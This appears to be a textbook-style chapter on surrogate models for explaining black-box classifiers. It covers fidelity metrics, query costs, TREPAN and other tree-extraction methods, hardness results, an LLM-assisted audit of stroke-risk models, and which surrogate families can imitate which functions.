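Laugel and colleagues also tried fitting the surrogate around the closest point at which the black box's output changes. On a credit dataset, average local fidelity was 0.85 with this method and 0.67 with LIME. They suggest measuring fidelity by the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so these figures aren't shares of matching labels. Guessing would score 0.5.

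### Target-model skill

Raw disagreement is difficult to compare across regions because some regions are harder to imitate. Burger's answer, published in November 2026, borrows the skill score from forecasting, which compares a forecast with a simple reference forecast. For a surrogate $g$, a black box $f$, a reference predictor $r$ and a distribution of evaluation inputs $\mu$, target-model skill is

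$$\mathrm{TMS}_{\mu}(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_{\mu}(g,f)}{D_{\mu}(r,f)},$$

where $D_\mu$ is the mean squared difference in probability over $\mu$. A score of one means exact agreement with the black box, zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the surrogate is worse than the reference. If the reference always returns the black box's average output on the evaluation inputs, target-model skill is the same as R². The 40% of errors that the loan tree removes is the equivalent for labels, with "approve everyone" as the reference.

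Burger tested the measure on the logistic surrogates for the half-moons data described earlier, fitting each to 3,000 samples around its input and scoring it on 4,500 new ones. The black box was a neural network that assigned every input being explained a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The reference always predicted the network's average probability over the 3,000 fitting samples.

| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Mean squared difference | Target-model skill |
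|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogates had about three quarters less error than the constant over the whole neighbourhood, but about a quarter less close to the input. The overall figure mostly reflects the outer samples. At the inputs themselves, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average.

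The surrogates probably did badly because the network's boundary is curved, which a logistic surrogate can't reproduce. Learning from labels, which don't show how sure the network is, is a less likely cause. When Burger fitted the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead, the error close to the input hardly changed (0.1093 instead of 0.1094).

The figure of 0.258 should not be taken as typical of local surrogates, because Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest. The samples also had a standard deviation of one unit in each direction, in a dataset only about three units wide, so each neighbourhood covered much of the data. A narrower sample would probably have given a better fit near the input.

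Skill also depends on the reference. Suppose a tree with a single split disagrees with the bank's black box on 35 of the 1,000 applicants. The larger tree's 30 disagreements are then an improvement of 14% rather than 40%. Both figures are correct, but the 40% measures how much the tree learned, while the 14% measures how much it gained from its extra splits. Burger offers no general threshold for an acceptable score, arguing that it depends on the application and the consequences of error.

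### Fidelity and task accuracy

These measures don't use the actual outcomes of the loans. With two classes, though, fidelity limits how far the surrogate's task accuracy can be from the black box's. Suppose the black box classifies 90% of the 1,000 applicants correctly. The tree differs from it on 30, so the tree's task accuracy is between 87% (if the black box is right about all 30) and 93% (if it is wrong about all 30). The accuracy of the surrogate that approves everyone could be from 85% to 95%. That surrogate may predict outcomes better than the black box, but it would still be useless for explaining the black box's refusals.

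A surrogate can also imitate well and predict badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with linear surrogates of neural networks. The tasks were regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

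A score near one means a linear model can reproduce nearly all of the variation in the network's outputs. The score describes the function the network learned, which may be more or less linear than the data.

For each dataset, Eshbaugh compared the network, a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs, and a linear baseline trained on the true values. The first dataset was an artificial one, used as a sanity check, with $y = x \sin x$ plus noise for $x$ between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network learned the curve almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), while the linearity score and the R² of both linear models were about −0.01.

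The main result came from the second dataset, on medical insurance costs. The linearity score was 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. But against the actual costs, the surrogate had an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear baseline. Someone who wanted a simple formula for insurance costs would have done better to fit a line to the data than to the network's predictions.

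The surrogate falls behind the baseline because it copies the network's errors. If the network had learned the average cost for every kind of customer exactly, the best line through its outputs would also be the best line through the costs, and the surrogate would match the baseline. But a gap of 0.11 is puzzlingly large. For least-squares fits scored on the data they were fitted to, it means that adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, an implausibly easy improvement for something as noisy as medical costs. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the data used for fitting and for scoring, or from how Eshbaugh trained the surrogate. Fidelity and accuracy are still distinct, but 0.11 is a poor guide to how much error usually results from confusing them.

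The third dataset was on house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested on both the middle and the tails. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle and in the top 10%, although the network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.52 in the middle to 0.93 in the top 10%. The surrogate's error rose less, from 0.72 to 0.84, so it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle but more accurately in the top 10%. In the bottom 10%, fidelity dropped to 0.29.

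Eshbaugh didn't study classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to them, but the loan arithmetic above shows that the two properties can diverge there too. The divergence can also favour the surrogate. TREPAN's trees, trained on a network's outputs, predicted the true labels better than trees trained on the data.

The right measure depends on the analyst's purpose. Explaining why the bank's classifier refused somebody requires fidelity, even to the classifier's mistakes. Replacing the classifier with the surrogate, or learning what makes borrowers repay, requires task accuracy, and the analyst should then compare the surrogate with a transparent model trained on the true labels.

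### Comparing two families fairly

Suppose the analyst also has a rule list that finds 42 of the black box's 50 refusals and adds 22 that the black box did not make. It disagrees with the black box on 8 + 22 = 30 applicants, as many as the tree does.

| | Approve everyone | Tree | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Refusals found | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Approvals matched | 100% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
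| Kappa | 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Baseline errors removed | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The rule list and the tree have the same overall agreement with the black box. The rule list is clearly better for explaining refusals, but the black box also refuses 75% of the people the tree refuses, compared with 66% for the rule list. Results for each class are therefore the minimum to report, and it is also worth breaking them down by groups of people, such as older and younger applicants.

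The comparison is fair only because both surrogates were tested on the same applicants and neither had been fitted to them. Some published figures do not meet the second condition. *φ-Table* (2025), for example, computes R² on the same sample it uses to fit its linear surrogate. Scores on the fitting sample favour a large tree, because it can memorise its training inputs far more easily than a sparse linear model can.

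With only 50 refusals, both recall figures are uncertain. If the applicants are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 46% to 72% for the tree and 71% to 92% for the rule list. The slight overlap between these intervals is a poor guide to whether the difference is due to chance, because both surrogates were tested on the same 50 refusals. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) uses McNemar's test for paired data of this kind, which counts only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the rule list finds 14 refusals that the tree misses, and the tree finds two that the rule list misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about four times in 1,000.

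Tredowicz and colleagues used a paired comparison to measure how much fidelity their scorecards lost by being simple. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards' balanced fidelity was 0.50 percentage points below that of the small networks, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.88. The loss was small but detectable. It would not have been detectable on a single class, since one extra error on a picture of a beagle changes balanced fidelity by 0.78 points.

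An interval also depends on what one treats as random. Liu and Yang compared surrogates that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote, using only queries, with an additive surrogate that an analyst fitted. Both approaches imitated the same 32 stroke models and were scored on patients outside the training set. The average R² was 0.976 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.959 for the analyst. Resampling repeated runs on the same stroke models gave an interval of 0.016 to 0.018 for the difference, while resampling the stroke models gave 0.012 to 0.022. Someone who wants to know which approach will do better on the next black box needs the wider interval.

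GPT-6 Astra's surrogates also had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Their higher fidelity may come partly from this extra size, so a fairer comparison would hold the number of terms equal or plot fidelity against size for both. Even then, equal scores would not mean that two surrogates reach their outputs the same way the black box does. Both *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) point out this limit.

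## Querying the black box and fitting the surrogate

Suppose the bank's analyst wants to grow a surrogate tree from the features of 1,000 past applicants. Labelling them takes 1,000 queries, and the program can use all 1,000 applicants to choose the split at the root. If every split divides the applicants evenly, after five levels of splits there are 32 nodes with about 31 applicants each. With so few applicants in a node, many candidate splits look equally good, and the program picks between them largely by chance.

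The analyst can invent applicants who would reach a node with few examples and query the black box about them, whereas someone learning from repayment records would have to wait for more borrowers. Bringing all 32 nodes to 1,000 examples each takes 32,000 − 1,000 = 31,000 queries. This may take seconds if the black box runs on the analyst's own computer, but it takes almost nine hours if a vendor's interface handles one query a second.

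### Why richer surrogates need more labels

A richer family also contains more surrogates that could match a sample by chance. With 20 yes/no features, a full tree with two levels of splits has three features to choose and four leaves to label, so there are 20³ × 2⁴ = 128,000 possible trees. With five levels, there are 31 features and 32 leaves, which gives about 10⁵⁰ trees.

A classic bound from learning theory turns this count into a number of queries. If $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate surrogates and the analyst labels

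$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

random inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that matches the black box on all $m$ has a fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$. For 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, the two-level trees need about 300 labelled inputs and the five-level trees about 2,400. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is roughly proportional to the size of the tree. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, similarly put it at about $s\log n$ examples for a tree of size $s$ over $n$ features.

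Small trees rarely match the black box on every sample. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the bound to trees that disagree with the black box on up to $k$ samples, and uses it to extract trees from language models being tested for gender bias. The formula is approximate and its requirement is slightly too weak, because the proof replaces $m$ with its smallest allowed value in a term that grows with $m$.

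Testing the fidelity of one finished tree takes fewer queries than guaranteeing fidelity in advance for a whole family of trees. If the tree agrees with the black box on all 59 fresh random inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that its fidelity is at least 95%, regardless of the tree's size. The extra queries that a more complex surrogate needs are used to fit it.

Being able to choose the inputs also helps in theory. An analyst who only has a log of past decisions is learning from random examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows, under an assumption from cryptography, that no method can always learn from random examples in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), even if the black box is a tree with no more leaves than there are features and the method may return any kind of model. Koch and colleagues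 note that polynomial-time methods exist when the analyst can make queries, although these methods return a layered logical formula or a polynomial instead of a tree.

### TREPAN step by step

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around the ability to query. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It queries the network for a label for every training example, and estimates from these examples how the values of each feature are distributed.
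2. It keeps a queue of nodes to expand, starting with the root. The next node is always the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node.
3. At that node, it collects the conditions on the path from the root and generates random inputs that satisfy them, until it has at least 1,000 inputs including the training examples.
4. It finds the best split on a single feature, then tries to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n question. At each step it adds a condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one.
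5. For each new child node, it queries further inputs. If it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs reaching the child have the same label, the child becomes a leaf. Otherwise the child joins the queue.
6. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

The priority in step 2 places the limited number of nodes where they remove the most disagreement. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04, so it comes before a node that 5% of inputs reach, with 60% fidelity, which scores 0.02.

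TREPAN needs 15,000 inputs to choose the splits in a balanced tree with 15 internal nodes. If there are 1,000 training examples, it can reuse them at each of the four levels, which supplies 4,000 of those inputs. It has to generate the other 11,000, plus the inputs for the leaf tests in step 5.

TREPAN's trees can be far more compact than trees grown from the data. On the largest of the four problems, recognising protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA examples, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and 36 symbols, while C4.5's averaged 155 internal nodes and 155 symbols.

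TREPAN's weak point is that it draws each feature separately when generating inputs, so it loses the links between features. If people with high incomes rarely have high debts at this bank, TREPAN will still generate many applicants with both, and use splits to imitate how the black box treats them. The m-of-n questions also cause trouble, and Craven and Shavlik had to restrict how often a feature could appear in them along one path, because otherwise finding an input that satisfies all the conditions could become a hard problem. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) adds that such questions are awkward with many features, and describes a successor that kept TREPAN's sampling but grew ordinary trees with CART, the standard tree-learning algorithm.

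### Sampling the inputs that reach a node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generated new inputs for every node, but used a better model of the input distribution. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which treats the inputs as coming from several overlapping clusters, each with its own bell curve for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster, but the mixture can preserve some of the links between them, for instance if one cluster has high incomes and low debts.

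To split a leaf, the algorithm turns the conditions on its path into a range for each feature, such as debt below 40% and income of at least 40,000. It then calculates how much of each cluster falls inside those ranges, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range. Every input generated this way reaches the leaf. Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again" trees (1996) generated inputs from the whole distribution and threw away those that missed the leaf, which could be 31 of every 32.

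After querying the black box $f$ on $n$ such inputs, the algorithm estimates the gain from splitting feature $i$ at threshold $t$:

$$G(i,t) = H(C) - H(C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(C \wedge x_i > t),$$

$$H(C) = \Pr[C]\Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big).$$

$C$ stands for the conditions on the path to the leaf. $H$ is zero if every input that meets them gets the same label, and larger when the labels are mixed and many inputs reach the leaf. The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain each time, and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size or no split has a positive gain.

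Bastani and colleagues tested their algorithm on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, with $n = 1{,}000$, and on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with $n = 200$. On both, its trees had higher fidelity than those produced by CART or by Breiman and Shang's method at every size tested. The algorithm also beat CART on all 12 other black boxes they tried. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.900 against CART's 0.818 for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, but only 0.970 against 0.967 for one trained on skin disease data.

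These datasets had between 97 and 569 records, and extra labels should help most when there are so few. With 100,000 logged applicants, even CART would have about 3,000 in each of the 32 nodes, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

The trees also became more repeatable with more queries, but slowly. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and counted how often two of them had the same split in the same position. This happened 52% of the time with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for Breiman and Shang's method.

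Bastani and colleagues proved that, as $n$ grows, their tree converges to the one the same algorithm would build from unlimited data. This is weaker than converging to the black box, or even to the best tree of that size. More queries remove the noise in each choice of split, but they can't correct errors that come from choosing splits one at a time.

### Greedy and optimal trees

A greedy algorithm takes the best immediate split and never revisits it. Suppose a black box approves only applicants who have a guarantor or a savings account but not both, and the four possible combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature leaves two groups in which half the applicants are approved. Neither split has any gain, so Bastani and colleagues' greedy algorithm would stop at the root, even though a tree with four leaves would match the black box perfectly.

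*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that for every depth limit there are datasets on which a greedy tree does hardly better than guessing, while the paper's own method, SPLIT, is almost perfectly accurate. SPLIT searches exhaustively for the top splits and fills in the lower ones greedily.

Vidal and Ferry cite several studies on real data in which optimal trees were only a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on unseen data. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), greedy trees are on average larger than optimal ones or, at the same depth, less accurate. These comparisons used true labels, but an analyst can run the same solvers on a black box's outputs.

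Computing time limits how deep optimal trees can be. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) puts the practical limit at a depth of four on most datasets. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (September 2026) found the same limit for the solver STreeD, which returned no trees deeper than four within ten minutes. A version that first reduces the number of features and samples reached depth seven, and where both versions finished, their training accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

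A depth of four allows 16 leaves, about as many as most people would want to read. Deeper trees also gained little in that experiment, with average training accuracy rising from 80.1% at depth four to 81.0% at depth seven. A surrogate might gain more from extra depth, because a black box usually gives the same output for the same input, while real outcomes contain noise that no tree can fit.

### Why finding the smallest tree is hard

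Better software will extend these limits but probably won't remove them. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that a version of the problem is NP-hard for a fixed dataset. Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that queries don't make the problem easy, which had been an open question.

Koch and colleagues start their proof from vertex cover, a problem known to be hard. Given a map of towns joined by roads, the task is to put police stations in as few towns as possible so that every road has a station on at least one end. They turn the map into a black box with one yes/no feature per town. It returns "yes" only if exactly two towns are switched on and a road joins them.

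In a tree that matches this black box, the path followed by the input with every town switched off must test at least one end of every road. If it tested neither end of some road, the input with just those two towns switched on would follow the same path and wrongly get the same "no". The towns tested on this path are therefore a valid choice for the stations, so if a map needs many stations, the tree must be large.

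For a map with $n$ towns and $m$ roads, the tree has size at least $k' + m$ if the map needs $k'$ stations, while a tree of size at most $k + m + mn$ exists if $k$ stations are enough. The term $mn$ is large enough to hide the difference between $k$ and $k'$, so Koch and colleagues add $\ell$ more blocks of features, which multiplies everything except $mn$ by $\ell + 1$. With enough blocks, a fast algorithm for finding the smallest tree could also quickly estimate how many stations the map needs, which is known to be NP-hard.

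The result holds even if the tree is allowed to disagree with the black box on a small fixed share of inputs, and even if the analyst already has the black box written out as a larger tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends it to trees that need only be within a constant factor of the smallest size. Looking only for small trees doesn't avoid the problem. For a fixed dataset, *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the worst-case running time must grow like the size of the data raised to a power proportional to the number of splits. This fits the experience that each extra level adds so much computation.

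These are all worst cases. A particular bank's classifier may be easy to imitate, and the analyst may accept a tree somewhat larger than necessary.

### How the difficulty depends on the family

Fitting a linear model by least squares is quick, even with many features. But finding the best model with at most, say, ten non-zero weights is NP-hard, because with $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets to choose from. Solvers still handle this problem better than they handle trees. Vidal and Ferry's survey gives the limits for linear models and rule lists in this table.

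| Family | Why the best fit is hard to find | Scale that exact methods have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear models | many possible subsets of features | up to 100,000 features, with thousands of samples |
| Rule lists | candidate rules multiply with the features | hundreds of thousands of samples, but few features |
| Decision trees | each split changes the data for those below | usually depth four |

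An analyst with many features may therefore have to rule out some families before comparing fidelity. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, a method for learning rule sets could not handle the 384 features of the diabetes data. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, describe the same problem for classifiers of text or online behaviour, which can have many thousands of features. The rule learner Ripper can't handle inputs that large, and methods that can may need hundreds of rules to imitate the black box closely. Ramon and colleagues grouped related features first, for example by replacing individual Facebook pages with topics, and the resulting rules imitated the black box better.

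### Surrogates that match on every input

Whether exact imitation is practical depends on both the black box and the surrogate. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing leaves is a quick way to check whether two trees are equivalent, but that checking whether a tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard.

Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced trees that reproduce a forest's output exactly, unlike the 1996 trees of the same name. The algorithm uses all the forest's thresholds to divide the input space into boxes, then finds the smallest tree that gives every box the same output as the forest. Even that tree can be large, and *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that its depth can reach the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees, so ten trees of depth three could need a tree of depth 30. Many of its regions contain no useful data, so analysts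 can shrink it somewhat by requiring an exact match only in regions where there are data.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows how to reconstruct a tree model from queries alone, if its interface returns counterfactuals as well as labels. In its example, the algorithm queries the point (0.5, 0.5) and receives (0.5, 0.4) as the nearest point with a different output. This reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The algorithm splits the space there and repeats this on each side until it finds no more changes. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature. With ten features and three thresholds each, that product is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

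*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a method for neural networks that works from their weights. It requires categorical features, so the user first has to sort numerical features into ranges. In the networks the paper studies, each hidden neuron returns the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

NN2Rules starts with the first layer and finds the combinations of feature values that determine whether each neuron's sum is positive. Under each combination, the neuron's output is either zero or a known linear formula. For the next layer, the algorithm combines the rules of the neurons that feed into it, adds up their formulas, and again works out when the sum is positive. It continues until it has rules for when the final output is "yes".

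Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that uses a tomato's colour and size to judge whether it is ripe. Both hidden neurons return 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The final neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for those tomatoes and −1 for the rest. The network therefore reduces to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

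Real datasets produce much longer lists. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden neurons on four datasets. They then tried keeping only the supported rules, those that apply to at least one training example. The full lists have 100% fidelity by construction, so the last two columns below are for the supported rules.

| Dataset | All rules | Supported rules | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
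|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income data, 96% of the rules describe combinations that never occur in the training data, and removing them lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. Lal and Mithal's conclusion that users can safely prune the lists is too optimistic for anyone who wants to understand the network's mistakes. Removing 38 of the 280 nursery rules made the list disagree with the network on almost half of the test inputs that the network got wrong. The network got few test inputs wrong (the percentages fit 32 for nursery admissions and 13 for car ratings), so the figures are rough. But the disagreements all go in the same direction, because an input that has lost its rule gets the default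 "no".

The income data have only 108,864 possible combinations of feature values, so an analyst with no access to the weights could also copy the black box exactly by querying every combination. The copy would be a lookup table too long for anyone to read, and the full list of 12,802 rules is shorter but hardly more readable.

### Surrogates built by a language model

In the methods above, a person chooses the surrogate family and a fixed algorithm chooses the queries. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, published in November 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra made most of these choices. Its only tool ran code that could query the black box, and it received no patient records, so it had to construct every input itself. But the instructions fixed the surrogate's general form as a sum of linear terms, terms that start to count above a threshold, and products of two features.

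Liu and Yang trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial, then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. The flaw was an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the results in advance, and a program applied them.

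A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The query budget was larger than the number of calls, because a single call can query the model on a whole array of inputs. On patients outside the training set, the surrogates' average error was 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for the human analyst's. For a patient with a risk near 50%, these errors are about 3.1 and 4.6 percentage points. Both did worst on the neural networks, where the error was 0.269 for the surrogates and 0.302 for the human analyst's.

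GPT-6 Astra had two advantages in this comparison. Its surrogates were longer, and it could adapt the terms to each model, while the analyst used the same 42 terms for all of them. A person with time to study each model might have closed some of the gap. Access to the black box's weights made little difference. On the two neural networks where this was tested, GPT-6 Astra's average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

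GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models, and Liu and Yang give a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. A script they wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, but GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw. It is unknown how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned.

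The runs reported many other problems along with the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described real but small jumps in models that are built out of steps. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no trace in the model of what they described. Even for the models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Someone has to sort through these lists, although a program can do much of the checking by querying the model further, without data on patient outcomes.

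## What linear models, trees, rules and mixed models can imitate

A surrogate from a family that doesn't suit the black box will imitate it poorly, however good the fitting method. A large enough tree can match any random forest, but there are very simple classifiers with two features that no linear model can match. We can calculate how closely each family can imitate three artificial black boxes.

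### One feature or the other, but not both

The first is the black box from the discussion of greedy trees. It approves applicants who have a guarantor or a savings account but not both, a pattern called "exclusive or". The four combinations of having or lacking each are again equally common.

A linear surrogate gives each feature a weight and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold $t$. The threshold must be above zero to refuse applicants with neither feature, and both weights must be at least $t$ to approve those with exactly one. Applicants with both features then have a total of at least $2t$, so the surrogate approves them too. It can match at most three of the four combinations, a fidelity of 75%.

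The result is worse if the analyst fits the linear model by least squares to outputs of 0 and 1. The best fit gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone, so its R² is zero. A reader might conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine every decision. A tree with four leaves matches the black box on all four combinations.

### Income higher than debt

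Suppose the black box approves everyone whose income in thousands of euros is higher than their debt in percent. Income and debt are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 100. On a square chart of income against debt, the boundary is the diagonal, so a linear surrogate with weights of 1 and −1 reproduces it exactly.

A tree can only cut the square parallel to its sides, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose it cuts the income axis into $m$ equal strips, then splits each strip once on debt, at the middle of the stretch where the diagonal crosses it. If the square's sides have length one, the tree is wrong on two small triangles in each strip. The two shorter sides of each triangle measure $1/(2m)$, so its area is $1/(8m^2)$, and the total error is

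$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

The tree has $2m$ leaves. Five strips, or 10 leaves, give a fidelity of 95%, and 25 strips, or 50 leaves, give 99%.

No other tree with as many leaves can do better. A leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal also contains the square whose diagonal is that stretch, and since a leaf has only one output, it must be wrong on half of that square. The sum of these errors is smallest when the leaves divide the diagonal equally, which again gives $1/(4m)$. A linear model is therefore worth trying when a surrogate tree keeps alternating its splits between the same two features.

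### Any one of three pairs

The third black box uses six yes/no features. It approves applicants who have *a* and *b*, or *c* and *d*, or *e* and *f*. A rule set needs three rules to copy it.

A straightforward tree checks one pair at a time and moves on to the next as soon as a pair fails. A tree for the last pair alone has three leaves. Each earlier pair adds one leaf for success and needs two copies of everything that follows, because the pair can fail at its first or its second feature. Two pairs therefore take 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 leaves, and three take 1 + 2 × 7 = 15.

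Reordering the tree's questions can't help much. There are eight ways to have exactly one feature from each pair, and each needs its own "refuse" leaf. Suppose an applicant with only *a* from the first pair shared a leaf with one who had only *b*. The path to that leaf couldn't test either feature, so the tree would also wrongly refuse someone who had both. With ten pairs, a rule set needs ten rules, but a tree needs at least 1,024 leaves.

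The next table compares the families on all three black boxes. For the second black box, it gives the sizes needed to reach 95% and 99% fidelity.

| Surrogate | One or the other, not both | Income higher than debt | Any of three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 75% at best | exact | 83% with equal weights |
| Tree | 4 leaves | 10 or 50 leaves | 15 leaves |
| Rule set | 2 rules | 5 or 25 rules | 3 rules |
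| Additive model with interactions | 1 interaction | exact without interactions | 3 interactions |
| Model-based tree with linear leaves | 2 leaves | 1 leaf | 4 leaves |

A rule set never needs more rules than a tree has "approve" leaves, because each path to such a leaf can be a rule. But even a short rule set can be hard to question when several rules together determine an output.

### Trees and rules on real classifiers

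In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) compared surrogate rule sets with single surrogate trees on ten datasets. To build the rule set for each classifier, they trained a random forest of 100 trees to imitate it, collected rules from the forest's paths, and selected a small set that covered as many inputs as possible. For the single tree, they used all of its rules. In both cases, every rule had to match the classifier on at least 85% of the inputs it covered.

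On most of the datasets, rules from the forest covered nearly every input with no more than two conditions each. The single tree needed longer rules for the same coverage because all its paths start with the same test, but it usually needed fewer rules. The forest rule sets had up to about 15 rules on nine of the datasets and more on the tenth, the obesity dataset. The experiment measured coverage and size but not how often the whole set matched the classifier, which could be less than 85% of the time because overlapping rules may contradict each other.

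In an earlier comparison, Bastani and colleagues found that their extracted trees, with 31 nodes, had substantially higher fidelity than rule lists and rule sets. The gap was especially large for the controller that balances a pole, where the tree used the four original measurements but the rule learners used 28 features made by sorting those measurements into ranges. They suspect that the extra features caused overfitting. If so, the result reflects how they prepared the data more than what rules can express.

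### Additive models and interactions

An interaction is a case where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the first artificial black box, a savings account helps applicants without a guarantor and hurts those with one. An additive model without interaction terms can't represent this, however flexible its curves are. One with pairwise terms has the form

$$g(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

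Each $h_i$ is a curve for one feature, and each $h_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features. If $x_1$ represents the guarantor and $x_2$ the savings account, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ reproduces the black box exactly. The third black box applies a threshold of 1 to the sum of three products, $ab + cd + ef$.

Pairwise terms also miss some interactions. If three features were independent and each present in half of applicants, and a black box approved applicants who had exactly one or all three, knowing any two of the features would give no information about the output. A surrogate would need a term for all three together.

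Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, measured what an additive surrogate loses without interaction terms. They trained a neural network on data from a formula that summed separate curves, with feature values between −1 and 1. They then fitted two additive surrogates to the network, one with curves made from small trees and one with smooth curves called splines. The formula's values ranged from about −7 to 9, and the surrogates differed from the network by a root-mean-square error of 0.08 and 0.07, respectively.

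Next, they added three interactions to the formula and trained a new network. The error rose to 0.35 for both surrogates.

One of the added terms was the product $x_1x_2$. Since $x_1$ is negative as often as it is positive, the effect of $x_2$ averages out to zero, and the fitted curve for $x_2$ did not change. The surrogates missed this interaction completely. They captured part of another, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, because its average over $x_3$ is $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which peaks at $x_4=0$ and can be fitted by the curve for $x_4$.

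An interaction term therefore improves fidelity by capturing the part of the joint effect that the separate curves can't. The root-mean-square value of $x_1x_2$ is 1/3, so it accounts for nearly all of the 0.35 error. Adding a term for this pair should reduce the error to about 0.1, while the other two interactions would hardly be worth including.

Finding the feature pairs that matter is hard in practice. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair included in the model adds a surface for the reader to study alongside the two features' curves. A GA2M (generalised additive model plus interactions) therefore includes only a few pairs.

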